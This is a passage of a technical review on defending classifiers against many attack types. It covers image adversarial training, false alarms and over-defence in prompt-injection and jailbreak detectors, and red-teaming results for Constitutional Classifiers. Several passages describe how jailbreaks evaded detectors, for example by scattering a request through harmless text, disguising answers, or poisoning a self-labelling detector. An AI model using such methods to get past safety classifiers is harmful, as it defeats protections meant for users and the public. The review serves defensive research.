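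The table shows average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with all 21 attack types, and the standard deviation over five runs. The training times are averages over CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of types | 51.23% ± 0.15 | 2,375 s |
| Random choice of type | 51.41% ± 0.40 | 2,387 s |
| "Avg" | 51.46% ± 0.23 | 47,241 s |
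| Bandit method | 51.79% ± 0.35 | 2,408 s |
| PCGrad | 52.07% ± 0.15 | 47,824 s |

The bandit method came within 0.3 points of PCGrad in a twentieth of the time. Random choice was just as fast, so almost all of this saving comes from using one attack type per step. The bandit method scored 0.4 points higher than random choice, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Its advantage was larger on photographs of house numbers, where it reached 57.8%, compared with 55.9% for random choice and 57.6% for PCGrad. Without the trade-off reward, its score there fell to 55.8%, so estimating the effects between attack types seems to help on some datasets.

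### What the averages can hide

On CIFAR-10, the headline average gives a weight of 6 to each of the three norm-based attacks and 1 to each of the other 18, so each of those 18 makes up only 1/36 of the score. If accuracy on one of them fell from 50% to zero, the average would drop by 1.4 points. PCGrad and "avg" differ by 0.6 points on this average, but the method with the higher average could still be 22 points less accurate on one attack. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives accuracy on the worst of the 21 types.

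The bandit method may neglect the worst attack type because its rewards depend on how fast losses fall, regardless of how high they are. A type with a high loss that has stopped improving earns no reward for itself, though the method still tries it occasionally. This suits the aim of raising the average as quickly as possible, but group DRO would give such a type more weight.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges if the losses are strongly convex and the share of steps spent on each type approaches a constant. The classifier then minimises a weighted sum of the losses, with those shares as the weights. The bandit method thus learns the weights for a weighted sum, so it can miss the same balanced solutions as any other weighted sum.

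An experiment in the appendix varied the importance weight on each norm-based attack while keeping the others at 1. It traces part of a real trade-off curve:

| Weight on each norm-based attack | Average, three norm-based attacks | Average, 18 other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 53.0% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 52.5% |
| 6 | 52.9% | 50.7% |
| 12 | 53.2% | 49.2% |

As in the budget example, the first improvement sacrifices little and later ones sacrifice more. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 gained 2.2 points on the norm-based attacks and lost 0.4 on the others. Raising it from 3 to 12 gained another 0.6 and lost another 3.3. A developer who tried only the weight of 6 from the main experiment would not see that a weight of 3 gives almost the same norm-based accuracy while losing much less on the other attacks. Trying several weights and plotting the results may therefore help more than switching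 to a better optimiser.

### Few uses in prompt-attack detectors

Few published jailbreak or prompt-injection detectors appear to use these methods, although all of them could work with text. Blended, tail and tilted losses need only a separate loss for each attack type, and PCGrad needs only a separate gradient for each.

The closest recent work, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains the language model itself, using a version of CAGrad to balance goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers found that the original CAGrad could overcorrect towards a goal the user considered less important, so they capped each goal's share of the correction at the weight the user had given it. On summarisation and safety tasks, their method achieved better trade-offs than earlier methods that also do without a separate reward model. If a developer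 applied this cap to attack types and set the weights by frequency, it could limit the correction for the rare attacks that need it.

Adjusting the decision threshold is simpler and requires no retraining. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a prompt detector on three attack families that differed from its training data. At the default threshold of 0.25, the detector caught all 60 prompts with added nonsense text and all 100 base64-encoded prompts, which it decoded first. It caught none of 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that restructures a harmful request, and gave them an average attack probability of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.03, it caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. The detector had therefore scored the DrAttack prompts higher than the harmless ones, but still below the default threshold. The paper suggests thresholds that adapt to the attack, which would require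 the system to recognise the type of attack before deciding whether the prompt is an attack at all.

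## What does catching rare attacks cost on harmless inputs?

A detector can catch more attacks by flagging more prompts, so accuracy on harmless inputs needs to be an objective too. Harmless prompts usually far outnumber attacks, so a small rise in the false positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are attacks. Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks reduces false alarms, but so far mainly on prompts much like those added to the training data. Similarly, adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images, though researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable.

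### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose an assistant receives a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them attacks. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.4% flags about 4,000 harmless prompts, and one with a rate of 4% flags about 40,000. In Fomin's tests, PromptGuard 2 and Llama-as-judge had false positive rates close to these. If the higher rate lets the detector catch 90% of attacks instead of 80%, it raises 360 more false alarms for each additional attack it catches.

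Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks. If a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, the detector catches a share $D$ of them and its false positive rate is $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

In the example, precision falls from 17% to 2%. A detector that catches 90% of attacks would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of the prompts it flags to be attacks.

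Test sets with many attacks hide this problem. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a detector that reached 89% precision when one prompt in ten was an attack, but only 7% when one in a thousand was.

Whether extra false alarms are worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed attack does $C$ times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector minimizes expected harm by flagging every prompt whose probability of being an attack exceeds $1/(1+C)$. With $C = 100$, that threshold is about 1%. However, a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts gives probabilities that are too high for real traffic, where attacks are rarer. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 in the training mix, but only 99 to 999, or about 9%, when one prompt in a thousand is an attack. At that rate, the 1% threshold corresponds to a score of about 91%, assuming the scores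 are accurate probabilities for the training mix.

Changing the threshold only moves a detector along its existing trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, whereas training can change the trade-off. Any of the multi-objective methods can include the loss on harmless inputs, $L_0$, as an objective, but the result also depends on which harmless inputs the training data contains. *PromptShield* compares a detector trained with ordinary chatbot conversations to one trained without them. Including the conversations greatly reduced false alarms on other conversations, but it also lowered detection of injections in application prompts from 70.9% to 53.7% at the strictest threshold tested.

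### Two detectors with opposite failures

Fomin also tested two public detectors, Deepset and ProtectAI v2, at their default thresholds. The table compares them with Fomin's probe, again tested only on datasets left out of its training.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Password extraction caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
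| Deepset | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| Probe | 67% | 68% | 68% | 79% | 6.5% |

Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks overall, but at its false positive rate it would flag about 823,000 harmless prompts a day in the example above. ProtectAI flagged far fewer, but it was only about twice as likely to flag an indirect injection as a harmless prompt. It also caught 0% of harmful requests, which matters less because its developers built it to find injections, and plain harmful requests don't contain any. Both detectors are fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model, so architecture can't explain why they fail in opposite ways.

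When a language model acts as the detector, the wording of its instructions can have a similar effect. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions:

| Instructions | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mention indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Include three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assign the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

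The second version did better than the first on both measures, so the basic instructions were not on the Pareto front. The "security analyst" version flagged 91.1% of harmless emails from BIPIA. Despite its otherwise impressive results, it had evidently not learned to distinguish emails with injections from emails without them.

### Over-defence and the PIGuard remedy

Detectors often treat words such as "ignore" as evidence of an attack, so they may flag someone who asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls this over-defence and presents a detector built to reduce it. The published version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renames the detector.

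The NotInject test set measures over-defence, which is when a classifier flags harmless prompts as attacks. It contains 339 harmless prompts written by GPT-4o-mini, each with one, two or three trigger words. These words rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless prompts, and a language model and three human raters filtered the list before the prompts were written. ProtectAI v2 flagged 43% of the prompts, and PromptGuard flagged 99%.

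Their remedy finds the detector's own trigger words and adds harmless prompts that contain them:

1. Train a detector in the usual way.
2. Give it every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flags reveals a bias.
3. Have a language model write 1,000 harmless prompts, each using one to three of the flagged tokens.
4. Add these prompts to the training data and train a new detector from scratch.

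Li and Liu tested this with and without adding 435 attacks in formats that were rare in their data, such as CSV files and base64.

| Training data | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Basic + rare-format attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Basic + remedy | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
| Basic + both | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

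Adding rare-format attacks improved detection but increased over-defence, much as Akhi's 24 added attacks made the detector flag harmless encoded prompts. The remedy more than reversed that increase and slightly improved detection. Retraining from scratch was important, because when Li and Liu instead fine-tuned the existing detector on the new prompts, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject, perhaps because networks are slow to unlearn a shortcut. A general method for reducing shortcuts lowered the share of NotInject flagged to 13.3%, but it also cut detection from 76.0% to 65.5%.

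These results probably overstate how well the remedy works on real prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added training prompts and the NotInject test, apparently from the same instructions, so the two are likely to be similar in style. PIGuard also flagged 14.3% of the other harmless prompts. That rate is far too high for an assistant that checks prompts from a million users, although the test prompts may be harder than ordinary traffic.

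### Harmless prompts also have rare types

Shire and Kim tested a similar remedy by adding 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data. They then tested two fine-tuned detectors on 600 harmless prompts written for the benchmark and 872 harmless prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions. The public prompts were about topics such as security and system prompts.

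| Detector | Benchmark prompts flagged, before | After | Public prompts flagged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The remedy almost eliminated false alarms on prompts that resembled the added ones but did little to reduce them on other prompts. Varying the number of added prompts from 100 to 419 made no clear difference on the public prompts. These tests are deliberately difficult, but on harmless prompts similar to its training data, the original DeBERTa detector had a false positive rate of only 1.2%.

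Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem either. In one training run, DeBERTa assigned an attack probability of at least 0.9 to about 32% of the harmless prompts in the two test sets. Even with the best threshold that kept its overall score on the main test high, it still flagged 22.6% of the public prompts on average.

DeBERTa wrongly flagged 59.1% of harmless public prompts that assigned a persona, set up a fictional scenario or asked the model to run something, compared with 24.7% of the others. Harmless prompts therefore seem to have common and rare types, as attacks do, and a low average false positive rate can hide a high rate on one type. A developer could try giving each harmless type its own loss and using group DRO, or adding harmless prompts from public collections, but Shire and Kim tested neither.

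*CAPTURE* (2025) matches the harmless examples more closely to the application. It places trigger words in realistic requests and trains separate detectors for Python programming, films and stocks. This approach may suit an assistant with a narrow purpose better than a general chatbot.

Some newer safety filters rarely flag harmless prompts for containing trigger words. On NotInject prompts with three trigger words, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positive rates of 0% for its own filter, LLaDA-Guard, 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and 10.6% for Granite. But a filter can also score well on this test because it rarely flags any prompt as an injection. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.3% of NotInject prompts but caught only 28.3% of attacks.

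### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

If a detector trained with a new method catches more rare attacks, it may be better at recognising them, or it may just flag more prompts. Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate separates these two explanations. Comparing them at the default threshold of 0.5 doesn't, because the same threshold can give different false positive rates on different detectors. Even when Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, the best threshold on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

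Comparisons between detectors should use a false-positive rate that a developer could accept. The table applies the best *PromptShield* detector's results to a million prompts, including 1,000 attacks.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

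Raising the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1% adds about three false alarms for each additional attack caught, and raising it from 0.1% to 1% adds about 30. A method that improves detection at 1% may therefore be of little use to a developer who can accept only 0.1%.

AUC does not show this difference, because 99% of the area it measures lies at false positive rates above 1%. PromptGuard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (PIGuard's earlier name), but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 12.8% of attacks, while InjecGuard caught 20.4%.

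A fair comparison also requires testing the detectors on the same harmless prompts. PromptGuard's developers had reported that it caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, far more than the 12.8% in the *PromptShield* test. Different attacks and different harmless prompts could both have contributed to the gap. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that adding a new detection method caused no extra false alarms on 56 harmless prompts in one dataset, but raised the number from 3 to 13 on NotInject's 339 prompts. The first result is weak evidence because 56 prompts are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 5%.

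Developers should choose the threshold on data they don't use for the final test. *PromptShield* chose its threshold on the test data and later recommended against doing so. The false positive rate may still change when users start sending different kinds of harmless prompts, so developers need to keep measuring it.

### TRADES and accuracy on unaltered images

For a robust classifier, the equivalent cost is lower accuracy on unaltered images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the classifier's error under attack into two parts:

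$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary, the line between inputs it assigns to different classes. Their method, TRADES, reduces both. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, it minimises

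$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is a score whose sign gives the predicted class, $x'$ is any version of $x$ that the attacker can produce, and $\phi$ is a loss that is large for negative numbers and small for positive ones, such as $\phi(a) = \log_2(1+e^{-a})$. The first term is small when the classifier labels $x$ correctly, and the second is small when $f(x')$ has the same sign as $f(x)$, whatever the true label is.

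A smaller $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on robustness. Suppose the original input has a score of 2, and the attacker can change it to −1. With $\lambda = 1$, the second term is 3.07, but it would be 0.18 if the attacker could only lower the score to 1. With $\lambda = 10$, the two values are 1.15 and 0.86, so preventing the change of sign reduces the term much less.

Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% accuracy under attack for TRADES, compared with at most 47% for a set of earlier defences in the same setting. It was also the basis of their winning entry in a 2018 competition on adversarial images.

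### When clean and adversarial gradients conflict

TRADES and similar methods add the two losses with a fixed weight, so their gradients can still conflict. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the gradient of the loss on unaltered images, $g_c$, and the gradient on attacked images, $g_a$. For small attacks, the two are related by

$$g_a \approx g_c + H\delta$$

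where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $H$ describes how the clean gradient varies with the image. With no attack, the gradients are identical. Larger attacks leave more room for them to differ, and the researchers prove that their measure of conflict grows at most in proportion to the square of the attack's size.

Their method sets a target $\gamma$ for the cosine of the angle between the training step and $g_c$. If the cosine of the angle between $g_a$ and $g_c$ is above $\gamma$, the method uses $g_c$ alone. Otherwise, it adds just enough of $g_c$ to $g_a$ to reach the target. For example, let

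$$g_c = (1, 0) \qquad g_a = (-2, 3) \qquad \gamma = 0.8$$

A small step against the equally weighted average, $(-0.5, 1.5)$, raises the clean loss. The conflict-aware method instead uses $g_a + 6g_c = (4, 3)$, and a small step against this lowers both losses. But the method prioritizes clean accuracy. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the step raises the loss on attacked images once the angle between the two gradients exceeds about 127 degrees. If the gradients are exactly opposed, the formula gives a step of zero, as PCGrad does.

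The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD and AutoPGD are gradient-based attacks, and the targeted attack tries to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class.

| Test | Equal weights | Conflict-aware, $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.4% | 86.6% |
| Small-change attack, PGD | 47.0% | 74.4% |
| Small-change attack, AutoPGD | 40.0% | 63.0% |
| Intermediate attack, targeted AutoPGD | 53.3% | 53.6% |
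| The same attack, twice as large | 27.6% | 26.1% |

The 27-point gain under PGD probably overstates the improvement in robustness. It disappeared under the targeted attack, and the conflict-aware model was only 35.2% accurate under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of small-change attacks. This suggests gradient masking. Xue and colleagues tried to rule that out with an attack that doesn't use gradients, but a network with no adversarial training was 70.3% accurate under the same attack, so the attack was too weak to rule it out.

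### Is the trade-off inherent?

Zhang and colleagues credit *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) with first showing theoretically that robust training may reduce ordinary accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, with one strong feature and 400 weak ones, illustrates how this can happen. A classifier that best combines all the features is about 99.5% accurate on unaltered inputs, but only about 14% accurate when a small-change attack reverses the weak features. One that uses only the strong feature is 97.7% accurate in both cases. A robust classifier has to give up the weak features even though they help with ordinary inputs, and more data would not change this.

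Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. Inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between narrow bands that are no wider than the attacker's largest change. A classifier that follows the bands makes no natural errors, but an attacker can defeat it on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. In this example, the attacker can move an input to a place where the correct label is different. That makes the example less relevant to photographs, because changing each pixel slightly does not usually turn a cat into a dog.

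*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes the loss to limited data instead. Even if one classifier could be perfect on both altered and unaltered inputs, adversarial training on a small sample may not find it. The paper's remedy is to train an ordinary classifier first and use it to label additional images. A robust classifier then learns from these and the original images, and is penalized when its predictions differ between the altered and unaltered versions of an image. The additional labels help keep its predictions close to the ordinary classifier's on unaltered inputs.

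Later results suggest that at least some of the loss is avoidable. When Wang and colleagues trained a robust model on 21 attack types, its accuracy on unaltered images rose along with its average accuracy under attack. But when Xue and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.9, accuracy on unaltered images increased from 86.6% to 90.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong attack, fell from 35.2% to 24.7%. Their method still trades one kind of accuracy for the other, though it may reach a better compromise than equal weights.

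## What can be done when attacks cannot be listed in advance?

A classifier that does well on every attack type in a list also does well on any mixture of those types, and almost as well on attacks that produce mostly the same inputs. Its performance on the list doesn't show how well it will do on attacks that produce different inputs. Developers can estimate how many attacks fall outside their list, but the estimate fails once attackers adapt. The most promising remedies are to define the harm to prevent instead of the techniques that cause it, or to keep updating the classifier as new attacks appear. Some new attacks have still got past classifiers built in each of these ways, so developers should test on attack types that they deliberately left out of training.

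### What a guarantee over a list covers

Suppose a classifier's error rate is at most $r$ on every listed attack type. Let $P_k$ be the distribution of inputs that type $k$ produces, and let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on input $x$, which lies between 0 and 1. For a detector, it is 1 if the detector misses the attack and 0 if it catches it. If attackers use type $k$ with probability $q_k$, their inputs follow the mixture $Q = \sum_k q_k P_k$, and the expected loss is

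$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \sum_k q_k\, \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell] \le r$$

The developer does not need to know the shares $q_k$, which is the main attraction of training for the worst case.

The guarantee weakens gradually for a new distribution $P$ that differs from $Q$. The total variation distance $d$ between them is the amount of probability one would have to move between inputs to turn $Q$ into $P$. It equals the sum of $P(x) - Q(x)$ over all inputs that are more likely under $P$, so

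$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \sum_x \big(P(x) - Q(x)\big)\,\ell(x) \;\le \sum_{x:\,P(x) > Q(x)} \big(P(x) - Q(x)\big) = d$$

The inequality drops the negative terms and replaces the loss in the others with its maximum, 1. The expected loss under $P$ is therefore at most $r + d$. With $r = 10\%$ and $d = 5\%$, the classifier gets at most 15% of the new attacks wrong. If the listed types never produce any of the new attacks, $d$ is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, so any error rate satisfies it.

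Total variation distance compares exact inputs, so it is a strict measure for text. Adding the same unusual sentence to every listed attack also produces a distance of 1, though a good detector may still catch all of these prompts. The bound also assumes that attackers choose a type without looking at the input. If they choose the best type for each input, $r$ must limit union risk instead of worst-type risk.

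### Estimating what the list leaves out

A developer can use a log of past attacks to estimate what share of the next attacks will be of new types. Suppose the log contains 1,000 attacks, and 30 of them are the only one of their type. If the developer removes one attack at random, there is a 3% chance that its type does not appear among the other 999. By the same reasoning, about 3% of the next attacks will be of new types. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

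More formally, let $p_k$ be the probability of type $k$ and $n$ the number of logged attacks. The expected number of types that appear exactly once, and the average probability that the next attack is of a type not yet seen, are

$$\mathbb{E}[f_1] = \sum_k n\,p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[m] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n}$$

Rare types make up nearly all of both sums. For them $1-p_k$ is close to 1, so $f_1/n$ is a good estimate of $m$.

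The estimate also gives an upper bound on the share of attacks a detector misses, even if it misses every attack of a new type. If it misses at most 10% of every logged type, it misses at most $0.97 \times 10\% + 3\% = 12.7\%$ of the next attacks.

The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides attacks into types. If every encoding counts as its own type, more types will appear only once, and the estimate will be higher. The log also contains only attacks that someone noticed, so it omits any type that always gets past the detector and that nobody reports.

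Adaptive attackers cause a more serious problem, because the formula holds only if the next attack comes from the same distribution as the logged ones. An attacker can try several new techniques in private, find one that works and use it for every later attempt. The share of new types then jumps from 3% to 100%, and nothing in the old log predicts the jump.

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, simulated this kind of adaptation with images of handwritten digits. An attack that takes one step along the gradient made an undefended network misread 98% of the altered digits. Retraining on those digits cut the error to 1.5%, but the attack worked again when they recomputed it against the retrained network. They repeated the retraining and recomputing for 80 rounds. In early rounds, the network resisted the attack it had just been trained on but not the next one. By the end, it was moderately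 robust.

They also trained a network to anticipate the attacker's response. That network resisted gradient attacks better than any network from the 80 rounds, but it was still partly vulnerable to attacks in which a second neural network learns to alter the images.

### Combining listed attacks

An attacker can also create an unlisted attack by combining two listed types. Tramèr and Boneh tested their "max" models against an attacker who splits a budget between two types, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change. The table shows accuracy under attack.

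| Images and attack types | Attacker picks one type per image | Attacker may combine them |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small-change and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small-change and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small-change and few-pixel | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Combining pixel changes with rotation helped the attacker much more than combining two kinds of pixel change. The small drop in the last row fits Croce and Hein's argument about linear classifiers, which is relevant because neural networks are roughly linear close to a training image. Combining two pixel attacks lowers a linear classifier's score by at most a weighted average of what each could do alone, so the combination can't do more than the stronger attack. This limit doesn't apply to rotation, because half of the allowed rotation can do more than half of the damage, leaving half of the allowed pixel change still available.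 Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in their artificial task, combining rotation with small changes is strictly stronger than choosing between them against linear classifiers that rely most on the strong feature.

The mixture bound does not cover these combinations, because a mixture contains some rotated images and some with altered pixels, whereas here every image can have both changes. Attackers can also combine techniques in prompts, for example by putting an encoded request inside a role-play story.

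### A listed attack that training neglected

Classifiers can also fail on attacks that were listed in advance. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) trained security classifiers against six methods of altering malicious samples. It compared "avg" and "max" training with a method that searches for the best weight on each attack. The method tries a set of weights, trains a classifier, measures the share of samples it classifies correctly under all six attacks, and uses the result to choose the next set. An adaptive attacker then looked for the most effective mix of attacks. The table shows how often the attacker failed.

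| Data | "Avg" | "Max" | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 4.9% | 3.9% | 98.2% |
| Malware | 14.7% | 0.6% | 91.0% |
| Twitter spam | 38.7% | 45.3% | 82.3% |
| Encrypted malware traffic | 48.7% | 55.3% | 83.3% |

On the intrusion data, the "avg" classifier resisted at least 98% of the altered samples under five of the attacks but only 4.9% under the sixth, which changes only a few features. Its average over all six was 83%. This is strong evidence that standard training can neglect a listed attack. However, the adaptive attacker did exactly as well as the most effective single attack in every cell of the table, so the results are not evidence about unlisted attacks.

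The optimised weights serve much the same purpose as group DRO and also require a list of attacks. The researchers acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee. They also limited the attacker by the size of the change to each sample's features, although some features of real traffic are much harder to change than others.

### Training on more varied attacks

For images, a developer can replace the list of pixel limits with one limit on how different the altered image looks, measured by a network that approximates human judgement. Adversarial training within that limit can cover colour shifts and slight distortions that nobody listed. It does not cover attacks that change the image more visibly than the limit allows, and it works only if the search during training finds the harmful changes.

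Text has no obvious equivalent of this limit, so researchers have tried to make the training attacks more varied. Using stronger attacks isn't enough. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to resist fixed injection templates, then added examples from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The added examples made the training attacks succeed less often, but the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. According to the paper, the attacker settled on a few phrasings that worked, so the model learned to resist only those.

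*CHASE* (2026) compares two sources of training attacks and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. Training on rewrites from a reinforcement-learning attacker reduced attack success by 43.2% on average, while training on attacks from a single published method, PAIR, reduced it by 28.6%. The model trained on PAIR resisted PAIR well but fell furthest behind the other model on the methods least like PAIR. Reinforcement learning helped in one of these studies and hurt in the other, which suggests that the variety of the attacks matters more than the way they are generated.

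Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, aim to widen the range of training prompts directly. Trained models still fail on simple changes, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it, and they attribute this to training sets that cover too little of the prompt distribution. Their method samples varied, plausible prompts and responses from a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually refining noise, and combines them with adversarial training. They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods. Because the method favours likely text, it seems better suited to unlisted rephrasings than to unlisted encodings.

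All three works train the language model that receives the prompts, not a separate detector. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DoubtProbe* that detectors such as guard models can't cover an open-ended set of jailbreaks, and that trying to broaden their coverage can make them refuse more harmless requests.

### Generating training data from written rules

The company Anthropic has built detectors from a list of harms instead of a list of attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method:

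1. The researchers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that name forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry.
2. A language model writes prompts and answers for each category.
3. Software translates and rephrases these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them. A language model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of known ones.
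4. The researchers train one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model writes them. They add large sets of harmless text to limit false alarms.

Checking the answers helps against unfamiliar attacks because every successful jailbreak must produce a harmful answer, whatever the prompt looks like. If a new threat emerges, the developers can add a rule and generate new data. The third step still depends on a list of techniques, and the classifiers became more robust as the researchers added techniques to it.

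In the first large test, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions. No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, but nine reports answered more than six at that level. Stopping universal jailbreaks is therefore easier than achieving low union risk. The prototype being tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in practice.

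A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without classifiers and needed 23.7% more computation. It blocked 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 5,681 attempts used techniques absent from the training data, so this is direct evidence of success on unseen attacks. The 95% figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the decision thresholds using their jailbreak test data. The attempts also all concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons.

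### Gaps in the first version and the successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two kinds of attack that evaded the earlier design. One hides a harmful request by scattering pieces of it through harmless text. The other gets the model to disguise its answer so that only someone who has read the prompt can understand it. Their remedy is an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt.

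The final system also needs less computation because a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and sends only about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned language model. The system then averages the two scores. The probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

The table shows how each system did when paid participants tried to break it. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

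| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two language models in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings in computation are clear, but the flaw counts are too small to establish how much safer the final system is. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Finding only one is therefore compatible with no improvement, though the exchange classifier's results and the identified gaps make some improvement likely.

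Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who they are. Participants found none that worked on all eight questions against the system with two language models, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding one.

Attacks that evade the classifiers can do less harm if they also make the model's answers worse. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%. The researchers take little comfort from this, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

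### Frequent retraining

Another option is to keep updating the detector as new attacks appear. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

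They then used the detector to label new prompts each week, added these prompts to the training data as if the labels were correct, and retrained the detector. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining on human labels instead of the detector's own did no better.

Self-labelling works when attacks change slowly enough for the current detector to recognise most of next week's. It also needs a good starting point, as the detection rates at a 0.3% false positive rate show:

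| Human-labelled data at the start | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The method is much weaker against sudden changes. Piet and colleagues tested it on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attack methods absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 10% for AutoDAN and 14% for GCG. Self-labelling could make such a gap permanent, because a detector that misses a new attack labels it harmless and then trains on that label.

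The high scores also come from a favourable test. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combine different harmful requests with only 76 templates sampled from a public website, so many templates recur from week to week. The researchers estimated each template's popularity from votes on the site. They also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who did could send many variants of a missed attack to train the detector to treat them as harmless.

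### Detecting an attack by its effects

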